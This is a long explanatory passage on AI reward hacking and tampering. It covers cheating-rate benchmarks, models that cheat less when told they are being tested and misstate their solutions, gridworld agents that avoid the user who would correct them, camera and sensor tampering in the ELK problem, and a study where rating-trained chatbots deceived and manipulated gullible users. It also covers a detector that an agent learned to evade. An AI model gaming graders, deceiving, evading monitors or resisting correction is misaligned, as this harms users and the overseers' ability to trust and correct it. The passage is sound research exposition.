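The newest models cheat less often in tests. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which scores 20 models on reward hacking. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

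| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest scores. Models can improve a lot from one generation to the next. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Small differences between models are less meaningful, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

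A low score indicates fewer shortcuts of many kinds, not just less tampering with graders. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The lower rates have two possible explanations. Training may have changed the models' aims, so that they now try to do what the user wants, or the models may have become better at predicting when a grader will penalise a shortcut. Training can produce either, because a developer who penalises every cheat that a monitor catches strengthens honest work, but equally strengthens cheating that the monitor misses and good behaviour that lasts only while the model expects a check.

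An experiment on Fable 5.2 gives some evidence for the second explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and added one sentence to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
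| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

When told that its behaviour was being tested, Fable 5.1 cheated about as often as it did otherwise, while Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often. A model that avoided cheating only because it cared about the user's purpose should have changed much less, since mentioning the test doesn't alter the task. A more charitable reading is that Fable 5.2 took the mention as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, though it is hard to see why a user who hadn't mentioned testing would have welcomed them.

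The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and the comparison covers only one environment. Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less than its predecessor even without the sentence, which is some evidence of real improvement. This evidence is imperfect too, because a model can suspect that it is being tested without being told.

Other observations by peralice suggest that planted opportunities to cheat (honeypots) now underestimate how much Fable 5.2 cheats. On an unfinished honeypot benchmark, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In some runs that the grader flagged but that looked honest at first, Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, stating figures that differed in important ways from those in its code. On an ordinary programming task whose grader had accidental flaws, it did an unusual amount of work outside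 the part that the grader measured and tailored its solution to the test cases. Overall, it appeared to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants hacks in a standard set of programming tasks so that a program can detect whether a model has used them. This is more reliable than asking people or other models to judge each transcript, and it allowed Efroni to test whether warnings in the prompt also prevent hacks that the warnings don't describe. But if a model can recognise a planted hack, its avoiding that hack may be weak evidence that it would also avoid exploiting accidental flaws.

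Anthropic's measurements confirm that its latest model is highly aware of tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal signs that the model thought it was being tested seemed to affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour look better or worse.

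The two explanations can also overlap. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek a grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. For example, a model that valued honesty, as its developers intended, might give an answer it believed to be wrong because the grader expected it, so that training would not make it value honesty less.

Gray Swan's scores can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra has good aims or expects a check, because it would score close to zero either way. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could provide better evidence. Researchers could train copies of Astra on documents that describe the grader as rewarding shortcuts and users as disliking them. If the copies still rarely cheated, that would be good evidence that Astra's aim had changed.

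## Goals defined over the state of the world

Step counters, air-quality monitors and grading programs all measure progress toward a target, and people or machines have found ways to fool each of them. One remedy is to define the goal by the state of the world instead of by a reading. A designer who wants an agent to guard a diamond would score the agent on where the diamond is, not on the camera's image of it.

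But the agent can't look up the diamond's location directly. It has only its world model, an internal representation of how the world is and what its actions would do, so the designer has to define the goal over the diamond as the model represents it. Defining the goal this way removes some reasons to tamper, but it also makes the goal depend on what the agent learns and on whether the designer's description identifies the right part of the model.

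### Scoring the model instead of the observation

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining goals over the state of the world as an answer to the delusion box. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how good it is. Hibbard's agent infers a model of the world from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the world in that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs when he can't see or hear them. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and infers from this that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he would avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing how they are.

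In one of his examples, the world contains something like a light switch. It keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new position at random. At each step the agent bets on the next position and earns 1 if it is right. The agent sees the switch through a sensor, which it can override to show any reading it chooses.

An agent that watches the sensor can predict three positions out of every four and has to guess the fourth, so it earns (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 per step on average. If it overrides the sensor, it loses track of the switch and is right only half the time. Overriding the sensor would earn more if the designer had rewarded bets that matched the sensor's reading, because the agent could then make the reading match every bet.

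| | Bet must match the reading | Bet must match the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the sensor | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Override the sensor | 1 | 0.5 |

In Hibbard's other example, the agent never observes the variable it is scored on and must infer it from two others that it can observe. The world usually follows a fixed pattern but departs from it 1% of the time, so an agent that stopped observing would gradually lose track of the true state. In both examples, the agent scores higher when it knows the true state, so it has a reason to keep its sensors working. In a fully predictable world, it could stop observing once it had learned the pattern, but it would still gain nothing by faking its observations.

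Hibbard admits that two examples are not a general proof. His method also needs some prior knowledge of the world. The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the goal starts as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for a part of its model that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. If it chooses the wrong part, such as the one that represents Smith's medical record, it has a reason to falsify the record.

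Defining the goal over the state of the world is also not enough, because sensors are part of the world. "The reward sensor reads 1" describes a state of the world just as "the diamond is in the vault" does. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent with the sensor goal would rig the sensor, even though its utility function is defined over states. The goal therefore must not depend on the sensor's state. This may be hard to ensure if the agent's model is a neural network and nobody knows which part of it represents the sensor.

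### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent might also rewrite the goal itself. Some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, so a capable agent could use the game's controls to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward, and even then it may not have one.

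In their grid of diamonds and rocks, the program starts with p and q, the points for each diamond and each rock, the wrong way round, at −1 and 1. Two paths lead from the agent's move to its reward:

move → positions of diamonds and rocks → reward

move → p and q → reward

The first path is the intended work, and the second is tampering with the reward function. To remove the second path, the designer can have the agent score every imagined future with its current values of p and q, even if the plan would change them. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for agents that can rewrite their own code. An agent that currently loses a point for each diamond would gain nothing by setting p to 1, because it would still count each diamond as −1 when comparing plans.

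This removes the direct path but leaves a longer one:

first move → p and q → second move → positions → score by the first p and q

If p and q change, the agent will later behave in ways that score badly by its present values. An agent that foresees this will protect its reward function, even from its designers. In the grid, it collects rocks and walks around the user who would correct it.

The alternative agent plans as if it would always act on its present function, even if that function changes. It has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the squares that change p and q. Its direct route passes through the user's square, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended.

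The table shows how the three agents would do in a grid with one diamond and two rocks, if they could push all three objects into the goal area.

| Agent | What it collects | Reward it observes | Reward by the designer's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises future reward readings | Everything, after setting p and q to 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its present function and protects it | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
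| Uses its present function and ignores future changes | One diamond, after the correction | 1 | 1 |

The protective agent never tampers to raise its own reward, but it does worse than the first agent by the designer's values because it starts with a mistaken reward function and keeps it. The third agent does well partly because of the layout. It doesn't avoid the user, but it wouldn't go out of its way to be corrected. Protecting the reward function is still useful if the function is right and the main danger is accidental damage.

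The argument for the third agent also depends on the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption can fail if others can inspect the function. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

Tomasik gives an informal version of this argument. He says that an agent that judges a plan beforehand by its present goals will usually reject rigging its reward. Such an agent could still wirehead by accident, for instance by changing its code without realising that this would corrupt its goals. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says that experiments may prove it wrong.

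Hibbard proves that an agent will never replace its utility function if it changes its program only when the change is a strict improvement by its present standards, and if nothing in its environment can read or alter the program. The proof applies equally to good and bad utility functions, so it would also cover an agent that wants rocks.

These results are about how an agent plans, but a trained agent may not plan this way. Metoyer's agents used the reset even though this left them with less reward.

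### The kinds of tampering that remain

An agent that keeps its reward function intact can still give it false information, such as the fake diamonds in the variant of the grid. The path is then

move → condition of the camera → image → reward.

Using the current reward function doesn't remove this path, because that function still takes the image as input. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite navigation, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

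One solution is a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations into account, so it could detect that the agent had visited the square that adds fake diamonds. In the simplest case, it could reward only one exact sequence, such as moving one step up, going right, and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right sequence could just program the agent to follow it.

Hibbard's approach is more practical. The reward function uses the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of the latest image. An agent that has added a fake diamond to its view can remember doing so, so its beliefs about the real diamonds need not change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, combining belief-based rewards with planning that ignores future changes to the reward function removes the incentive to tamper with either the reward function or its inputs.

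One of these assumptions is that the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a diamond is in place and stores this as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old order would then reward the agent for losing the diamond.

Other problems remain. The agent can exploit a badly chosen reward function without tampering with anything, someone else can tamper with the agent, and the agent may influence the people who correct it. Everitt and colleagues describe a design that addresses the last problem in some cases. The agent predicts what reward function its user would have given it if it had followed a harmless fixed plan, such as walking to the user and waiting, and then pursues that function. It therefore gains nothing by avoiding the real correction, but it may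 ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

Isolating or encrypting the reward machinery can also help. Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences would work however capable the agent is, so they try to remove the incentive to tamper.

### Treating reward as evidence

A designer may not be able to write down a utility function, especially for a goal as vague as making people happy. In value reinforcement learning, the agent is uncertain about its true utility function and uses rewards to learn about it. Everitt and Hutter hoped this approach would combine the convenience of giving rewards with the tamper resistance of a goal defined over the world.

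Treating reward as evidence doesn't remove the incentive by itself, because an agent can manipulate evidence. In their example, a chess-playing agent considers two possible utility functions, both of which give 0 to an undecided game. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the first, which gives −1 to a lost game, and 1/3 to the second, which gives +1 to a lost game.

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and rigs its reward sensor to read 1. Only the second function gives 1 to a lost game, so the agent would conclude that this function is the true one and that it has done perfectly. It expects 0 if it keeps playing, so it prefers to lose and fake evidence that losing was the goal. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

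They fix this with a constraint that compares two of the agent's beliefs about each state, s:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show reward r.
- C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of the state is r.

The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s the action could lead to. A working sensor reports the true utility, so B and C should agree unless something has corrupted the sensor. After the agent loses and rigs the sensor, B assigns probability 1 to a reading of 1, but C assigns only 1/3 to a true utility of 1, so the constraint forbids the plan.

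Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make a person more confident that there is milk inside, although seeing milk should. If the person opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes, they already know what they will see, so they learn nothing about whether the fridge contains milk.

Among the permitted actions, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected utility under its current beliefs about the goal. Losing honestly has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent keeps playing. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't choose an action in order to arrange what it will learn from them.

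In a small simulation, the agent could move to any of 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. Under most settings, the constraint allowed the agent to choose only states with a working sensor.

One advantage of the constraint is that it doesn't require a list of forbidden ways to tamper. But the agent's two sets of beliefs must already agree about working sensors. In the simulation, Everitt and Hutter achieved this by using two states in which they knew the sensor worked. They left open how closely the beliefs must agree, and their proof covers only an agent that takes a single action.

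The designer also has to choose which utility functions the agent considers. One possibility, from Cohen and colleagues' argument, is that the goal is whatever the reward sensor reads. No reward can refute this interpretation. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might do no harm if the agent considers them very unlikely from the start, but the designer would then be relying on the agent's initial beliefs.

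### The vault and the camera

Belief-based rewards require a way to find out what the agent believes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the Alignment Research Center's first report, addresses this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that controls a vault built to protect a diamond. The vault has many sensors and machinery that the AI can use in complicated ways to stop thieves.

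The AI has learned to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program looks for a sequence that leads to good pictures. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others tamper with the cameras so that they still show the diamond after a thief has taken it. To make accurate predictions, the AI may need to represent the tampering. It then has knowledge that isn't visible in the pictures but would change people's opinion of the plan. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge.

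The obvious approach is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", using examples for which people know the answer. The AI can do well on these examples either by reporting the state of the vault as its own model represents it or by predicting what a person who saw the camera images would believe. Both methods give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, but they differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

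More careful labelling doesn't solve this. If the questioner makes mistakes, training rewards the AI for repeating what the questioner believes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even if the questioner never makes mistakes, the AI has no reason to prefer telling the truth over telling people what they think is true. A second camera would expose some tampering, but an AI that can predict what both cameras will show can also plan to fool both.

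The Alignment Research Center held a competition for solutions, evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. It offered the prizes for promising strategies, so the awards don't mean anyone had solved the problem.

### Experiments on detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned the vault problem into a test for language models. It provided four text datasets, in which each example had several measurements meant to show whether some outcome had occurred. When all the measurements were positive, a detector had to decide whether the outcome had occurred or something had tampered with the measurements. The tested methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The paper recommended building better benchmarks and training agents that could tamper, which would measure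 success more directly.

Researchers have since studied models known to be hiding something. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reviews this work. Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" models whose behaviour changed when the prompt contained a certain cue. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret and compared prompting the model with examining its internal activations as ways to discover it. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) argued for using censored language models because they withhold real knowledge rather than a planted secret.

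In one of the most successful experiments, Ryd and colleagues (2026) worked with models that hid their abilities, including some that performed well only when given a password. They first trained such a model on annotated examples of a weaker model's work, then used the weaker model to reward it. This recovered almost all of the hidden performance.

These results show that training can draw out knowledge a model would otherwise withhold. But the review points out that researchers tested the methods on models that weren't built to resist them. An agent that tampered with a camera to earn reward might have a reason to hide the tampering, so the success rates may not carry over to the vault.

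### A limit on training by feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on what feedback can achieve. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same reports, so they can check an answer about rainfall. But the reports don't record sunshine, so the developers can't give feedback that depends directly on it. The AI may still be able to infer whether the sun was shining from the other measurements.

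The AI may know more than the developers even if both have the same data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that shares its laser measurements with its operator. The operator sees only a cloud of points, while the drone can work out the shape and distance of nearby objects.

In the proof, one agent reports its own beliefs and another predicts which answer the evaluators would accept. If the feedback is always correct, both can get a perfect score in training. A training method that responds only to behaviour and treats equally capable agents alike therefore has no basis for choosing the honest one. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no such method can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback.

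The qualifier "with certainty" matters because the theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce the dishonest agent, and one kind of agent might be easier to learn than the other. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internals, such as the probes in Goodfire's experiments. However, those probes learned from labels supplied by Gemini, and developers would lack labels for successful tampering.

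### When the agent's concepts change

Even an agent that reports its beliefs honestly may come to describe the world in terms that no longer match its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the set of states and objects in an agent's model its "ontology". In the paper's example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. After this ontology shift, the agent can't use the old definition of its goal to decide what to do.

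A goal defined by sensor readings avoids this problem, because the agent can change its theory of the world without changing what the sensor reads. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reading is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. A goal defined over the state of the world resists such manipulation, but it may lose its meaning when the agent's theory changes.

de Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one. He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions.

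His program searches for a translation in each direction between the two models, so that each can reproduce the other's predictions about movements and observations. The best result from ten runs matched the ends of one model with the ends of the other and divided the new middle position between two old ones. The last column in the table adds a different goal, to stand in the old second position, and shows how the same translation would treat it.

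| New position | Matching old position | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged, partly because the agent's sensor identifies the right end in both models. The second goal becomes partly ambiguous because the new middle position half satisfies it. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Better translations are sometimes possible. For example, physicists worked out what temperature means in quantum theory, but they had to do this for temperature specifically, and a goal such as human happiness has no comparable theory.

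In 2020, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a related difficulty, the pointers problem. What people want depends on things in their own models of the world, including things they never observe directly. An AI's model may be more accurate than theirs and still contain nothing that corresponds to those things. For example, someone might want the ghost in their house to be at peace. An AI with a perfect physical description of the house could not work out from it how to satisfy this wish, because there is no ghost. Most wishes are less confused, but a wish for a fair society or a friend's happiness also refers to something that has no label in a model of particles.

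The goal of keeping the diamond in the vault needs the same kind of translation. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Even "the diamond is in the vault" is a statement in terms of the human's model, and somebody has to find what corresponds to it in the AI's.

### Whether a picture can count as the moon

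Byrnes considers a goal anchored to a concept the agent has already learned. He imagines a person who comes to love the moon because someone they greatly admire calls it wonderful. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, this person would not tape a white paper circle to the ceiling and persuade themselves it was the moon. They would judge that plan by their present values, by which a paper circle does not count as the moon. Byrnes suggests that developers might similarly find the activity in an agent's network that represents a good outcome and give it a high value. The agent would then have no reason to deceive itself about whether it had achieved that outcome.

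One commenter objects that a person can only care about the moon as they understand it. If they think the moon is just the white circle they see when they look up, a paper circle will satisfy them. Correcting them may also be hard, because they will judge the correction by their existing values. A huge rock in space is harder to protect than a paper circle, so by those values, accepting the correction would leave them worse off.

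Byrnes answers the claim that people can value only what they perceive by noting that they can value, for example, the wellbeing of creatures too far away ever to observe. This reply doesn't address the worry that an agent may have the wrong concept. An agent that judges plans by its present values won't deliberately replace the moon with a picture. But if those values already count a picture as the moon, judging plans by them preserves the mistake. This is why the protective agent in Everitt's grid keeps collecting rocks.

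Byrnes accepts that developers could choose the wrong concept. If they look for the concept "moon" by watching which parts of the network are active while a character in a video talks about the moon, they might pick out "someone talking about the moon" instead. He proposes further checks, such as studying when that activity occurs and what it connects to. He also admits that a concept may split as the agent learns more, and that his plan gives developers no control over which part the agent ends up valuing.

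### Applying general results to particular machines

Arguments about utility functions and causal diagrams are meant to hold for agents of any design. Farr and colleagues argue in their MoSSAIC project that a theory that applies to every substrate has to leave out the details of each one, and that these details often determine how a real system behaves. People then have to add them back through trial and error for each new system.

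For example, quicksort and mergesort both sort a list of n items in a number of steps that typically grows in proportion to n log n, so in theory they are equally good. But a processor can read data from its small, fast cache about 300 times faster than from main memory, and quicksort makes better use of the cache. Programmers likewise had to rewrite many algorithms for graphics chips before deep learning could take full advantage of the chips. The general theory was correct, but it didn't cover how to do this work.

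The results on reward tampering need similar work, because whether an agent protects its present reward function can depend on details of its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of SARSA and Q-learning, two standard algorithms that estimate how much reward an action will lead to. SARSA updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the action with the highest current estimate. Some versions of SARSA may therefore take future changes in behaviour into account and resist correction, while Q-learning may ignore those changes. A designer who switched algorithms to speed up training could unintentionally change whether the agent resists correction.

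Farr and colleagues hope that researchers can describe an idea such as "deception" informally and have AI do much of the work of translating it into a precise definition for each kind of machine. They call parts of this proposal speculative. Using AI could make the translation much faster, but someone would still have to check that each definition captured the original idea.

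## Goals defined by human approval or in ordinary language

A designer who can't work out which part of an AI's world model represents a clean office could let people judge the result, since they can recognise a clean office without a definition. The designer could also write the goal as a principle in ordinary language, such as "be honest with the user", and train the AI to follow it. Both approaches state the goal in terms people care about, but someone or something still has to decide in each case whether the AI has met it.

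### The person as the measuring instrument

When the goal is approval, the reward chain runs through a person:

outcome → what the person notices → what the person thinks of it → rating → reward signal

When a goal is defined by a person's approval, that person is part of its physical implementation, and an AI can interfere with them much as it could with a camera or a reward function. It can hide a failure from them, or persuade them to want something else, which changes the standard they judge by. It can also use flattery to raise the rating, even if they have noticed everything and still want the same things.

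*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant program that learns from its user's ratings. If the program gets the user addicted to games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings rise. The user gives these ratings sincerely, which makes the tampering harder to detect than physical tampering such as putting cotton in an air sampler.

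Kumar and colleagues count this as tampering because they measure success by what the user would have wanted before any manipulation. That standard is hard to apply, since people also change their preferences for good reasons. A music teacher who gets a pupil to love opera has changed what the pupil will approve of, but few people would call this manipulation.

### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to exploit the people who rate them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, then repeated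 the process with the updated model. They chose this method because companies get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free.

The experiment used about 128,000 different opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | What users tended to reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the risks |
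| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | To say that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the harmful choice | To play down the harm so that the user went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

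In the first experiments every user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hearing a hard truth, so the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. These users' background information implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward, because encouraging everyone would have lost approval from the other 98%.

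This targeting makes the problem hard to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the scores, which made the model look safer, but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

When the researchers let the models write private reasoning before replying, the models rarely reasoned about ratings. They usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues warn that this reasoning may not reflect how a model chooses its reply. If it does, the models learned to manipulate people without trying to get approval, which is consistent with Turner's account of reward.

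The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues admit that their advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of people give ratings like these. They also cite Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

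A similar problem affected a real product a few months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The incident supports the concern about flattery, but it isn't evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

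Flattery now seems easier to reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten known problems, including flattery and deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those devised by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents worked by improving scores on public tests, and tests of that kind did not detect the targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' study. The longer conversations are a better check, provided that some involve the sort of user a model would target.

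### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way for an agent to learn from approval that it can influence. In ordinary training, the agent acts and then receives a rating of that action, so an action that tampers with the rating never gets an accurate one. Having a person rate every action before the agent takes it could prevent this, but would be very slow.

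Their method, decoupled approval, has the agent choose two actions at each step. It takes the first and asks for a rating of the second:

1. The agent observes the current state, s.
2. It draws an action, a, from its current policy (its probabilities for each possible action).
3. It independently draws a second action, k, from the same policy.
4. It carries out a, which may tamper with the rating.
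5. The supervisor rates k, and the agent reads the rating, which may now be wrong.
6. Training makes k more or less likely according to that rating.

If a tampers, the inflated rating goes to whatever k happens to be. Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent reads, and the agent currently chooses each action half the time.

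| Action being rated | True rating | Average reading in ordinary training | Average reading with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours tampering by 9 points. With decoupling, tampering adds an average of 5 points to the readings for both actions, so work keeps its true lead of 1 point. If the agent tampered with probability q, the average readings would be 1 + 10q for work and 10q for tampering, still 1 point apart.

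Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient methods in general. Let δ(s, k) be the true rating, c the amount that tampering adds, and ∇ log π(k | s) the direction of adjustment that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term is the product of two averages, because c depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the term vanishes and only the true ratings remain. This guarantee holds only on average, since individual updates can still reward tampering by chance.

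The agent also has to be myopic, meaning that it considers only the rating at the current step. The supervisor accounts for long-term consequences by giving low ratings to actions that will turn out badly. Current-reward-function optimisation uses a related separation, in which the agent judges plans by a function that those plans can't change.

### Tests with apples and movable blocks

The researchers tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each feedback value is the distance between two physical blocks along one axis, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes the feedback it reads. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too. In the comparison with a personal assistant, the blocks stand for the user, and moving them for changing the user's preferences or ratings.

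The main task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large one was worth 10. The large apple was in a locked room, and taking it ended the episode. The best plan was to gather the small apples, stand on a sensor to unlock the door, and then take the large apple. An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
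|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best decoupled agent had the same rate.

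Much of the improvement came from myopic approval rather than decoupling. Approval agents without decoupling mostly gathered apples and didn't seek out chances to tamper, but when they came across a block, they threw it to get a high reading and then went back to gathering. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, although the Q-learning version still tampered in 19% of episodes unless it was corrected for how often it queried each action.

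The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages over two training runs per agent. The ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task using the true reward, so they were much more accurate and plentiful than human ratings would be.

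### What decoupled approval needs

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the supervisor is rating. Some condition on tampering is necessary, because an agent that could overwrite every rating with a constant would learn nothing from them. But Uesato and colleagues consider their condition too strong for many real situations. It fails for actions that specifically raise their own ratings, which they call self-aggrandizing.

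With people, the difference might be between putting a user in a good mood and changing their opinion. A good mood may raise the user's rating of every suggestion by a point, which decoupling handles. But if the assistant persuades the user that flattery is kind, the user will rate flattery higher and honest criticism lower, so using flattery can raise its own rating. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough, but they don't prove this.

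The method also needs accurate ratings of actions that nobody has carried out. The supervisor has to imagine what each action would lead to, which is harder than judging a result. Uesato and colleagues suggest that other AI systems could help, but those systems would be part of the substrate too.

Decoupling also doesn't help if merely reading a proposal misleads the supervisor. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, a user who read the false reply "your flight is booked" would probably approve of it whether the model had sent it or only proposed it. To rate the reply correctly, the user would need to know that the booking had failed.

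### How a written constitution enters training

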